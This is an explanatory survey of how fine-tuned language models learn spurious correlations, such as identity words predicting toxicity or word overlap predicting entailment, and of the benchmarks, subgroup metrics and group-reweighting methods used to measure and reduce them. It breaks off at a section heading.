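# Reducing spurious correlations in language model fine-tuning with prior knowledge

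## Small training sets that fit more than one rule

Fine-tuning trains a language model further on labelled examples of one task, such as detecting abusive comments, after the model has learned from a large body of general text. If the examples are few or one-sided, they may fit several rules for assigning the labels, and the model can learn one that its trainers never intended. A *spurious correlation* is a link between a feature of the input and the label that holds in the training data but is not part of the intended rule. One family of remedies builds *prior knowledge*, or a *prior*, into the training, meaning what the trainer knows before seeing any labels.

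### Loss, gradient and LoRA

A language model uses millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn a text into probabilities for the words that could come next. In classification, those words are the labels. For each training example, the trainer computes the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, 0.69 at $p = 0.5$ and 4.6 at $p = 0.01$, so it is by far the largest for confident mistakes. Plain fine-tuning adjusts the weights only to lower the average loss over the training set.

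The gradient, $g$, is a list of the slopes of that average loss, one per weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Each update moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta g$, where $\theta$ is all the weights and $\eta$ is the step size. The trainer repeats this for each batch, and one pass through the whole training set is called an epoch.

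Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many researchers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves a pretrained weight matrix $W$ fixed, trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, and adds their product, giving $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$. The rank $r$ sets how thin they are, and $\alpha$ scales the addition. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses $r = 8$, so a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs about 65,000 trained numbers instead of 16.8 million. Training fewer numbers doesn't protect against learning a bad rule, since a cue as simple as the presence of certain words probably takes very few to learn.

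### One set of comments, two rules

Suppose a trainer has 100 comments, 50 of which name an identity group. Of these 50, 48 are toxic; of the other 50, two are. (Real toxicity data show a milder version of this pattern.) The intended rule is to call a comment toxic if it attacks or demeans someone. But a model could also call a comment toxic whenever it names a group, and it would be right 96 times out of 100. A decision rule like this, which a model learns from a spurious correlation, is a *shortcut*. The four comments it gets wrong, such as a harmless remark about a women's football team, are *counterexamples*.

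The loss shows how little stands between the two rules. A model that follows the shortcut with 96% confidence has an average loss of 0.168, against 0.693 for a coin toss. The four counterexamples alone contribute 0.129 of that 0.168. Take them out and both rules fit every remaining label, so that training can push the loss towards zero under either. Gao and colleagues write the tie as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(\theta_{true}) \approx \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(\theta_{spurious}),$$

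where the two sides are the losses, on the same training set $\mathcal{D}$, of a model that follows the intended rule and a model that follows the spurious one. Nothing in the data then favours the right model.

The general name for this condition is underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, apply the term to any training procedure that can return many different predictors with about equal scores on held-out data of the same kind. An ordinary test set does not expose the problem, because it contains the same correlation as the training set. For models in vision, medicine and language, they trained copies that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and found that copies with matching scores on ordinary tests behaved differently on tests of specific behaviours.

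D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a structural conflict, in which the spurious feature helps on the training distribution and the best-scoring predictor has to use it. They give the example of a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around lesions they already think are cancerous. The marks reflect the doctor's judgement, so ignoring them would make the network less accurate in training.

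A biased set of comments can have both problems at once, and a formula in Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, measures the structural part. Assume that, once the label is known, the cue $s$ and the rest of the text are independent. A classifier that fits the training distribution perfectly then has log-odds (the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$) equal to those of the ideal, cue-blind classifier plus a constant:

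$$\lambda(s) = \log \frac{P(s \mid \text{toxic})}{P(s \mid \text{harmless})}.$$

For the 100 comments, this constant is $\log(0.96/0.04)$, or about 3.2. If a comment names a group and its wording alone would justify a 10% probability of toxicity, the perfectly fitted classifier assigns it a 73% probability. Collecting more comments in the same way would make the estimate of the constant more precise but would not change its true value.

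*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) tested how people and models handle labelled examples that fit more than one rule. The models saw the examples in the prompt, with no training. Each sentence had two features that could explain its label. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor place. Two labelled sentences, one per class, could not show which feature mattered, but an instruction naming the feature or a longer run of examples could. With the instruction, people scored perfectly on all but one of six tasks, and among the models, only the largest ones trained on human feedback came close. Those models are long out of date, but the study is still useful because it shows that one sentence about the task can resolve the same ambiguity as many extra labels, at least for a reader able to use it.

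### Why the number of counterexamples matters

A small sample has the same expected share of counterexamples as a large one, but it is more likely to have none. If 4% of comments break the pattern, a random sample of 25 contains none of them about 36% of the time, compared with under 2% for a sample of 100.

*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) examines this problem mostly in natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails, or logically guarantees, the second. In the standard training set, MNLI, pairs that share most of their words are usually entailments. A test set called HANS contains pairs that share most of their words but are not entailments, such as "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" and "The manager saw the tourists". A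 BERT model trained on MNLI from random weights scored 49.9% on HANS, about chance. The pretrained version scored 62.5%, and the larger RoBERTa scored 77.1%.

Tu and colleagues looked for a source of the pretrained models' performance on HANS other than the breadth of the pretraining text. Among MNLI's 393,000 pairs, they found 727 counterexamples, which are non-entailments where every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. They then ranked the non-entailment pairs by overlap and deleted those with the most overlap first. After a cut of 6.4%, most of the pretrained models fell to near chance on HANS. Deleting the same number of pairs at random did not change the scores.

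A second test, on whether two questions mean the same, gives the sharper comparison. Here the group used a BERT model trained on several datasets together. Deleting 228 counterexamples from a main training set of 364,000 question pairs lowered accuracy on the adversarial test from 45.9% to 38.2%, whereas deleting 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. Accuracy on the ordinary test stayed at 91.3% throughout, so a trainer who watched only that number would have seen nothing. (None of these adversarial scores is good. Even the best is below a coin toss.)

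The number of counterexamples a model needs depends on the pattern. When Tu and colleagues trained directly on the adversarial data, all models quickly reached 100% on HANS, which is built from a handful of templates. On the question pairs, whose sentences are longer and more complex, the models struggled to reach 90% after nearly 12,000 examples. Counterexamples also take longer to learn. Accuracy on the ordinary inference test levelled off after about three epochs, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth.

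A large training set does not help by itself if it lacks counterexamples. In *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) removed the non-positive reviews that mentioned colour from a set of about 70,000 shoe reviews. The accuracy of DistilBERT, a small pretrained model, then fell from 55.5% to 48.2% on reviews that mention colour and stayed about the same on the rest. Removing non-positive film reviews that mention music had almost no effect.

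### Current models

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 indicates that models many times larger than BERT (2018) still have this problem, though the results are less uniform than the older work suggests.

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned two newer models with LoRA on 1,000 MNLI examples. At the rate Tu and colleagues counted, a random thousand would contain about two full-overlap counterexamples. Llama 3.1 8B scored 92.0% on ordinary MNLI pairs and 39.2% on the non-entailment half of HANS, while Qwen 2.5 7B scored 92.8% and 45.1%. Both scored above 99% on the entailment half. This pattern is characteristic of a model that answers "entailment" whenever the words overlap. There is no comparison run of the same two models on all of MNLI, so it is unclear how much of the failure comes from the small training set.

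Matton and colleagues' October 2026 comparison is cleaner because it keeps the size of the training set fixed and varies only the correlation. They fine-tuned six open-weight models of 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families, to tell attorneys from paralegals in 2,000 short biographies. In the biased set, 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women. The test set reversed these proportions. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random paralegal as more paralegal-like than a random attorney, where guessing scores 0.5. The models averaged 0.378 after training on the biased set, which is worse than guessing, and 0.945 after training on a set balanced for gender. Without fine-tuning they averaged 0.762, so training on the biased set made them worse at this test, even though about a hundred of its examples went against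 the correlation. Few real deployments would reverse a correlation so completely, and each model had a single training run, but a gap of 0.57 between the biased and balanced sets is hard to attribute to chance.

The other task shows that a pretrained model may already rely on a spurious cue before fine-tuning. The models had to grade mathematical solutions accompanied by a user's opinion, which was again mostly misleading at test time. Before any fine-tuning, they already tended to follow that opinion, with an average AUROC of 0.113.

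In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence that spurious patterns do not always reduce accuracy. They trained Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on arithmetic, document questions and constrained writing, with a spurious pattern in either 10% or 90% of the data. Accuracy was often lower at 90%, most clearly when every preferred answer to a document question was "no answer". In arithmetic it barely changed, and in some runs it rose. A likely reason is that a model can learn many of these patterns and still do the task. For example, it can learn that good solutions contain the word "number" and still do the sum correctly, whereas a comment classifier that decides by group names does not use the rest of the comment. The risk is greatest when a model can choose an answer from the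 cue alone, as it can when classifying short texts.

### What a trainer can add

The obvious fix is to add more counterexamples, which is a good choice when they are easy to collect. When they are not, as is often the case, the trainer may still know something about the task that the labels do not show. This knowledge comes in several forms.

| Form of prior knowledge | In the example of the comments |
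|---|---|
| Group labels | A tag on each comment: names a group or does not |
| Word list | The group names, which should not decide the label |
| The pretrained model itself | Its representation of a comment before fine-tuning |
| Sentence about the task | "Naming a group does not make a comment toxic" |
| Direction in the weights | A direction of change that increases reliance on group names |

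The five forms of prior knowledge differ in how much effort they take and how much they cover. Group labels require someone to tag every example, while a single sentence can cover the whole task. A word list catches only the words on it. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that has linked food to positive reviews and so misreads a complaint about a Thai steak, a dish absent from its training data. Any of the five forms can also be wrong, and a method that enforces it will then enforce the mistake.

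One place for the knowledge is the loss. Gao and colleagues give the general form:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{data} + \lambda\, \mathcal{R}_{prior}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{data}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy, $\mathcal{R}_{prior}$ is a term that grows as the model departs from the prior, and the weight $\lambda$ (unrelated to the $\lambda(s)$ above) sets how strongly that departure is penalised. Their own method, Contrastive Prior Steering, builds $\mathcal{R}_{prior}$ from one sentence that states the right rule and one that states a wrong one. Reweighting examples fits the same form, since giving an example extra weight amounts to adding its loss again. When two rules fit the data equally well, even a small added term can lead the model to favour one of them, and D'Amour and colleagues found signs that imposing the right behaviour need not lower the ordinary score. In a structural conflict,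 the term has to outweigh a real reduction in training loss, so $\lambda$ matters much more.

The trainer can also apply prior knowledge directly to the gradient, computing $g$ from the data as usual and changing it before the update. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this with gradient projection, which removes one direction from $g$ at each step. An added loss term also changes the gradient, to $\nabla\mathcal{L}_{data} + \lambda \nabla\mathcal{R}_{prior}$, but a large enough data gradient can still outweigh the prior term. Projection prevents the update from moving along the removed direction however large the data gradient is, which helps only if that is the right direction to remove.

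Experiments then need to test whether the prior makes the model robust, meaning that it labels harmless comments that name a group about as accurately as harmless comments that do not. They also need to test whether a model trained on a small set with a prior can match one trained by plain fine-tuning on all the data. Matching that model would not show robustness, because a full dataset collected in the same way has the same correlation, and the model trained on it may be following the shortcut too.

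## Test sets and subgroup measures

An ordinary test set has the same spurious correlation as the training set. To check for shortcuts, researchers therefore either build a test set in which the cue no longer predicts the label, or tag ordinary test examples by subgroup and score each subgroup separately.

### Wikipedia comments and identity templates

In *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, Liu and Avci (2019) trained toxicity classifiers on comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. They used 95,692 comments for training, 32,128 for choosing settings and 31,866 for testing. Human raters marked a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave the discussion. Of the training comments, 9.7% are toxic.

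To avoid the bias in the real comments, Liu and Avci also tested on artificial sentences. A person writes a template such as "Being ___ is wonderful" (harmless) or "You are a moronic ___" (toxic), and a program fills the blank with each identity word in turn. Every identity word appears in the same sentences with the same labels, so if a model scores "I am gay" and "I am straight" differently, the difference must come from the identity word.

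*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) uses a template set with 50 identity terms and about 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. The sentences are short and blunt, so they reveal only large errors tied to particular words. Liu and Avci add that the templates may carry the biases of the people who wrote them. Templates also favour any method that starts from the same word list. For example, a classifier that replaces every listed word with one placeholder has to treat all versions of a template identically, however it handles identity mentions that are not on the list.

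### Jigsaw and CivilComments

Borkan and colleagues at Google's Jigsaw unit also released a much larger set of 1,804,875 real comments from online forums, 8.0% of them toxic. Crowd workers rated all of them for toxicity and tagged about 450,000 for the identities they mention. Because people did the tagging, "same-sex marriage" can count as a mention of gay people even though it contains no identity word from a typical list. The team used models to preselect some comments that were likely to mention an identity, so the tagged comments are not a random sample.

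Comments that mention certain groups are toxic more often than the overall 8%. The rate is 13.7% for comments that mention women, 21.3% for transgender people and 28.4% for homosexual people. The last rate gives a value of about 1.5 for the constant $\lambda(s)$ defined earlier, less than half the 3.2 in the invented set of 100 comments. Under the same assumptions, a perfectly fitted classifier would raise a comment's probability of toxicity from 10% to 34% because it mentions homosexual people. This increase is enough to cause many false alarms if the threshold is low.

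*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks that test models on data that differs from their training data, includes a version of the tagged comments called CivilComments-WILDS (CivilComments for short). It has 269,038 comments for training, 45,180 for validation and 133,782 for testing, and all comments on the same article are in the same split. *WILDS* merges some of the rarer identities so that each group has at least 500 toxic and 500 harmless test comments. The resulting eight identities and two labels make 16 subgroups. These overlap because one comment can mention several identities, and a comment that mentions none belongs to no subgroup.

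| Identity mentioned | Harmless test comments | Toxic test comments | Toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 12,092 | 2,203 | 15.4% |
| Female | 14,179 | 2,270 | 13.8% |
| LGBTQ | 3,210 | 1,216 | 27.5% |
| Christian | 12,101 | 1,260 | 9.4% |
| Muslim | 5,355 | 1,627 | 23.3% |
| Other religions | 2,980 | 520 | 14.9% |
| Black | 3,335 | 1,537 | 31.5% |
| White | 5,723 | 2,246 | 28.2% |

The shares vary a lot. In these data, a mention of Christians is a weak predictor of toxicity, while a mention of Black or white people is a fairly strong one. A model can therefore learn a different shortcut for each group, and a method that corrects one shortcut may leave the others unchanged.

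Toxicity labels are also partly a matter of opinion, and CivilComments settles disagreements by majority vote. Raters may disagree more about some groups than others, in which case a low score for a subgroup partly reflects unreliable labels. *WILDS* could not separate this effect from worse model performance on the subgroup, because that would have required a good model trained on one group alone and there was too little data. Comments that mention Black people, for example, make up less than 4% of the training data. The identity tags also describe whom a comment mentions, not who wrote it, so the benchmark cannot show whether a model penalises the way members of a group write.

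Wrong labels can also make a shortcut more attractive during training. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, analyse a linear classifier with enough capacity to memorise its training set. Suppose the cue agrees with the true label in a share $\gamma$ of $n$ examples, and a random share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong. A model that follows the intended rule has to memorise the $n\eta$ wrong labels. A model that follows the shortcut has to memorise every example where the cue and the recorded label disagree, which comes to $n[(1-\gamma)(1-\eta)+\gamma\eta]$. The shortcut's extra burden is the difference:

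$$n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta).$$

For the 100 invented comments, this is 4 examples if all the labels are correct, 3.2 if 10% are wrong and 2 if 25% are wrong. Label errors therefore have an effect rather like deleting counterexamples. In Qiao and Low's theorem, the model learns the shortcut if the shortcut is simpler than the intended rule by more than this number of examples multiplied by the complexity that memorising one example adds.

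They also corrupted 10% of the training labels in a version of CivilComments with four subgroups. With ordinary training, accuracy on the worst subgroup fell from 69.2% to 59.8%, although some of that drop may be due to the general harm of training on bad labels. They did not estimate how many of the original labels are wrong.

### Word overlap and planted cues

For natural language inference, researchers usually train on MNLI and test on HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. HANS targets three related shortcuts, each of which leads a model to answer "entailment" too readily:

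| Shortcut | Answer "entailment" if the second sentence... | Pair for which this is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the first | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | is an unbroken run of words from the first | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the first | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

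For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, making 30,000 in all, half of them entailments. To avoid testing unfamiliar grammar, they used only verbs that appear in the needed constructions at least 50 times in MNLI.

They also counted the MNLI pairs that support or contradict each shortcut. For lexical overlap, they found 2,158 supporting pairs and 261 contradicting ones, so the shortcut is right 89% of the time when it applies. (Tu and colleagues' count of 727 counterexamples is higher, presumably because they matched words differently.) The 261 pairs are weaker evidence against the shortcut than their number suggests, because in 133 of them only the first sentence contains a negation, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get those right by learning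 a second shortcut, that a negation in only one sentence means contradiction, while still relying on overlap everywhere else.

MNLI has three labels, "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction", but HANS has only two. McCoy and colleagues take the model's highest-scoring label and count both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "non-entailment", because it was often unclear which of the two fitted their pairs. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 100% on the entailment half of HANS and 0% on the non-entailment half, or 50% overall. Accuracy on the non-entailment half is therefore the more important measure, but the entailment half matters too, since a model could improve on the non-entailment half simply by answering "entailment" less often. Averages within a half can also hide large differences between types of pair. McCoy and colleagues' BERT model scored 39% on one kind of lexical-overlap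 counterexample and 0% on pairs that swap subject and object.

CEBaB, a collection of short restaurant reviews, allows a more controlled test. Human writers edited the original reviews to change the opinion of one aspect, such as the food or the service, while keeping the rest as close as possible to the original. An experimenter can plant a cue by filtering the training reviews. For example, one could keep only positive reviews that praise the service and negative reviews that criticise it, and then test on reviews where the two opinions differ. The experimenter then knows what the shortcut is and how strong it is. But good service is also a real reason to like a restaurant, so a model that ignores it completely would be making a different mistake. (AmbiMath and Diagnostic Anchoring, two sets from Gao and colleagues, have planted cues with no such legitimate role.)

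### Scoring one subgroup

Take a subgroup of 200 comments, 30 of them toxic. A classifier catches 15 of the toxic comments and wrongly flags 6 harmless ones.

| | Classifier says toxic | Classifier says harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 30 toxic comments | 15 true positives (TP) | 15 false negatives (FN) |
| 170 harmless comments | 6 false positives (FP) | 164 true negatives (TN) |

Accuracy is $(TP+TN)/200$, or 89.5%. That sounds good, but a classifier that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 85%. The F1 score is stricter because it leaves out the correct answers for the other class. For the toxic class (F1+) and the harmless class (F1−), it is

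$$F1_{+} = \frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN} = \frac{30}{51} \approx 0.59, \qquad F1_{-} = \frac{2TN}{2TN+FP+FN} = \frac{328}{349} \approx 0.94.$$

Macro F1 is the plain average of the two classes' F1 scores, here about 0.76. The classifier that never flags anything has a toxic F1 of 0 and a Macro F1 of 0.46. Macro F1 therefore separates the two classifiers much more clearly than accuracy does.

F1 still does not distinguish between kinds of mistakes, because its formula adds false positives and false negatives together. Suppose a second classifier catches 20 of the 30 toxic comments but wrongly flags 18 harmless ones. Its toxic F1 is 40/68, the same 0.59 as the first classifier's, and its Macro F1 is 0.75, but it raises three times as many false alarms. For a shortcut based on identity words, this difference matters most because the typical error is to flag a harmless comment that mentions a group.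 A method can raise toxic F1 by catching more abuse without reducing those false alarms.

The two error rates measure false positives and false negatives separately. The false positive rate, $FPR = FP/(FP+TN)$, is 3.5% for the first classifier and 10.6% for the second. The false negative rate, $FNR = FN/(FN+TP)$, is 50% for the first and 33% for the second.

### Comparing subgroups

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy over all subgroups $g$:

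$$\text{WGA} = \min_g \text{Acc}_g.$$

The answer depends on how the researcher draws the subgroups. If the 200 comments form one subgroup, the first classifier's accuracy on it is 89.5%. CivilComments would split them by label into a toxic subgroup with 50% accuracy and a harmless one with 96.5%, and would use the 50% as worst-group accuracy. *WILDS* splits by label because a model can be equally accurate on comments about two identities while wrongly flagging harmless comments about one and missing abuse of the other. *WILDS* acknowledges the drawback that worst-group accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally serious. Readers also can't tell which kind of error the reported minimum reflects unless the researcher names the subgroup.

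Liu and Avci instead measure how far the error rates for each identity term $t$ lie from the overall rates. The false positive equality difference (FPED) and false negative equality difference (FNED) are

$$\text{FPED} = \sum_t |FPR - FPR_t|, \qquad \text{FNED} = \sum_t |FNR - FNR_t|.$$

If the overall false positive rate were 2%, the first classifier's subgroup would add 0.015 to FPED. Both measures are sums, so they grow with the number of terms. Fifty terms that each differ from the overall rate by five percentage points give 2.5, while ten give 0.5, so results are comparable only when they use the same list of terms. Zero is the best value, but it means only that the error rates are equal, so a classifier that never flags anything also has an FPED and an FNED of zero.

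### Scores without a threshold

A toxicity classifier usually gives each comment a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a comment counts as toxic. All the measures so far depend on that threshold, but AUC (the AUROC described earlier) depends only on how often a toxic comment scores higher than a harmless one. Borkan and colleagues calculate AUC on three selections of comments. Let $D_g^+$ and $D_g^-$ be the toxic and harmless comments that mention group $g$, and let $D^+$ and $D^-$ be the toxic and harmless comments in the rest of the data, called the background.

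| Measure | Comments compared | A low value means |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | $D_g^-$ and $D_g^+$ | The model confuses toxic and harmless comments about the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | $D_g^-$ and $D^+$ | Harmless comments about the group score too high |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | $D^-$ and $D_g^+$ | Toxic comments about the group score too low |

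An early version of Perspective, a public toxicity classifier, shows why a single measure is not enough. On template sentences containing "homosexual", its Subgroup AUC was 0.98 and its BNSP AUC was 1.0, but its BPSN AUC was only 0.43, which means that a harmless sentence with the word scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more often than not. Subgroup AUC alone would not have revealed this shortcut, because the word raised the scores of toxic and harmless sentences alike. *WILDS* makes a related objection, that Subgroup AUC assumes a user could set a separate threshold for each group.

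A smaller shift can escape all three AUCs. To detect it, Borkan and colleagues compare comments with the same label. For toxic comments, their average equality gap is

$$\text{Positive AEG} = \tfrac{1}{2} - P(\hat{y}_i > \hat{y}_j),$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the score of a random toxic comment from the background and $\hat{y}_j$ that of a random toxic comment about the group. The Negative AEG does the same for harmless comments. Both run from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero means that neither set tends to score higher. A later version of Perspective had a BPSN AUC of 1.0 for "black" but a Negative AEG of 0.32, so a harmless sentence with the word outscored a harmless one without it about 82% of the time. A single threshold could still separate toxic from harmless sentences, but a badly chosen one would produce more false alarms for that word.

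### Averages and small subgroups

Many papers reduce their subgroup scores to one number, and a plain average can hide a bad result. Scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.60 average 0.86. *HateXplain* (2020), a benchmark for hate speech detection, uses a power mean of the scores $m_s$ over $N$ groups instead:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} m_s^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

If $p = 1$, this is the plain average. A negative $p$ gives more weight to low scores. With $p = -5$, the same four scores average 0.75. Worst-group accuracy counts only the lowest score.

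The lowest score is often the least certain, because the subgroup is small. In the example of 200 comments, the classifier caught half of the 30 toxic comments, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 33% to 67%. The smallest subgroup in CivilComments has 520 comments, which still leaves a margin of about four percentage points either way if accuracy is near 50%. Taking the minimum also biases the result downward. If a model's true accuracy were exactly 80% on each of 16 separate subgroups of 520 comments, the lowest measured score would average about 77% by chance alone.

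Gao and colleagues average their toxicity results equally over four gender groups from the Jigsaw data: female, male, transgender and other. They do not report how many test comments each group has, but their scores suggest that the "other" group may have 34. With one version of their method, they report 94.1% accuracy, a toxic F1 of 0.875 and a non-toxic F1 of 0.962 for this group, which match two errors in 34 comments. With another version, the scores match three errors in 34. A multiple of 34 would also fit, so the size is only an inference. If the group does have 34 comments, one extra error lowered its Macro F1 from 0.918 to 0.872, and the four-group average by more than a percentage point.

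## Training with group labels

A trainer who knows the spurious cue and has tagged it in every training example can group the examples by label and cue. Comments fall into four groups, because each is either toxic or harmless and either names an identity group or doesn't. The trainer can then give more influence to the groups that contain counterexamples to the spurious correlation. The finished model needs no tags because it reads only the text. Most of the evidence dates from 2019 to 2024 and comes from BERT models with about 110 million parameters, so the scores are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how a current model would perform.

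### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give the objective as

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell_i(\theta),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$.

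For the 100 invented comments from earlier, we can simplify the arithmetic by merging the four groups into two: the 96 comments that fit the shortcut and the four counterexamples.

| Model | Loss on the 96 | Loss on the 4 | Average over all 100 | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the shortcut with 96% confidence | 0.041 | 3.219 | 0.168 | 3.219 |
| Follows the intended rule with 80% confidence | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.223 |

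The shortcut model has the lower average loss, so plain fine-tuning favours it. Group DRO favours the other model because the shortcut model's worst-group loss is 14 times higher.

Training only on the worst group at each step would be unstable. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a weight $q_g$ for each group and repeat four steps:

1. Pick a group at random and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the example's loss and $\eta_q$ is a step size.
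3. Rescale all the group weights so that they add up to one.
4. Update the model with the example's gradient multiplied by $q_g$.

Suppose both groups start with a weight of 0.5, $\eta_q$ is 0.1, and the losses stay at the shortcut model's values. One draw from each group then raises the counterexamples' weight to 0.58, and ten draws from each raise it to 0.96. The procedure adds less than 5% to the training time.

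Group DRO stops helping once the model has memorised the counterexamples, because even the worst group's training loss is then close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned BERT on MNLI. The spurious cue was a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing") in the second sentence, which often goes with the label "contradiction". They divided the data into six groups by label and by whether a negation was present. The smallest group, entailments with a negation, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs. After long training, the group DRO model got at least 99% of the training pairs right in every group, but its worst-group test accuracy was 66.4%, against 65.7% for plain fine-tuning. When they stopped training early, group DRO reached 77.7% and plain fine-tuning 66.0%, though average accuracy was slightly lower with group DRO (81.4% against 82.8%).

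### Balancing the groups

A simpler method gives all groups the same total weight. The trainer can draw examples from rare groups more often, or discard examples until every group is as small as the smallest. With equal weights, the average loss in the invented example is 1.63 for the shortcut model and 0.223 for the model that uses the intended rule, so balancing also favours the intended rule.

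Balancing and group DRO can still produce different models if some groups are harder than others. A model with group losses of 0.05 and 0.35 has a lower average loss across groups than one with 0.22 on both, but a higher worst-group loss. Sagawa and colleagues prove that some fixed set of group weights leads to the group DRO solution if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys). The loss of a neural network is not convex, and they construct a small example in which no fixed weights work. On MNLI, equal weighting gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, slightly below plain fine-tuning.

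Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues compared these methods on BERT in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021). They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. They used the four groups described above for CivilComments, so its scores are not comparable with those for the benchmark's 16 subgroups.

| Method | Group labels in training | CivilComments, worst group | MNLI, worst group |
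|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | No | 61.3% | 67.6% |
| Reweighting by class | No | 67.5% | 68.0% |
| Discarding by class | No | 51.2% | 64.9% |
| Reweighting by group | Yes | 72.0% | 69.6% |
| Discarding by group | Yes | 71.8% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 69.9% | 78.0% |

Group DRO's clear advantage on MNLI agrees with the earlier result, but on CivilComments simple balancing does at least as well. One reason may be that the CivilComments cue is weak. By Idrissi and colleagues' group counts, naming any identity adds a constant $\lambda(s)$ of only about 0.43 to the log-odds of toxicity, enough to raise a 10% probability to 15%. A negation word in MNLI adds about 2.0 to the log-odds of contradiction against entailment. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes CivilComments as having no obvious spurious correlations, only very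 uneven groups. Much of the improvement on CivilComments probably comes from correcting for the rarity of toxic comments, since reweighting by class, which ignores identity, gains 6.2 points, compared with 10.7 for reweighting by group.

Discarding examples until the six MNLI groups are the same size leaves 9,126 pairs, about 4% of the training set. Fine-tuning on those pairs gave slightly higher worst-group accuracy than plain fine-tuning on the full set. But the pairs came from a large pool in which every pair's group was known. A random sample of 1,000 MNLI pairs would contain about seven entailments with a negation, so balancing the groups would leave about 42 pairs. A random sample of 100 would have about a 48% chance of containing no entailments with a negation.

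Researchers are still developing methods for group robustness, as in *ProME* (2026). For larger language models, Matton and colleagues' experiment with biographies somewhat supports balancing, but their balanced set had as many examples as the biased one. A trainer who balanced the biased set by discarding examples would keep about 200 of the 2,000, and the comparison does not test whether 200 would be enough.

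### Balancing by class during long training

Class labels come with the dataset, so balancing toxic against harmless comments requires no extra tagging. Class balancing can fail if training runs too long. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (NeurIPS 2024), LaBonte, Hill and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on CivilComments for 20 epochs. Harmless comments outnumber toxic ones by nearly eight to one, so the researchers either drew each toxic comment about eight times as often or multiplied its loss by about eight. With both methods, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training and ended no better than without balancing.

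They attribute this to the model memorising the smaller group of toxic comments, those that name no identity, because it sees each of them so often. This explanation fits the evidence, although they did not isolate the cause. It would also explain why reweighting by class worked for Idrissi and colleagues, who trained for seven epochs and chose the best epoch using group-labelled validation data.

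LaBonte and colleagues got better results by combining the two forms of balancing. They discarded harmless comments until there were three for each toxic one, then drew equally from the two classes, so that each toxic comment came up only three times as often as each harmless one. Worst-group accuracy averaged 77.6% over three runs. This is higher than any CivilComments result in the table above, including those that used group labels in training, though the comparison is loose because the training settings differed. They also found that choosing the ratio by worst-class accuracy, which needs no group labels, led to the same choice.

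Across five BERT models of 4.4 to 109 million parameters, larger models generally did better on the worst group when the researchers balanced the classes suitably. With no balancing or the wrong kind, larger models did no better or did worse, most clearly on CivilComments.

### Retraining only the last layer

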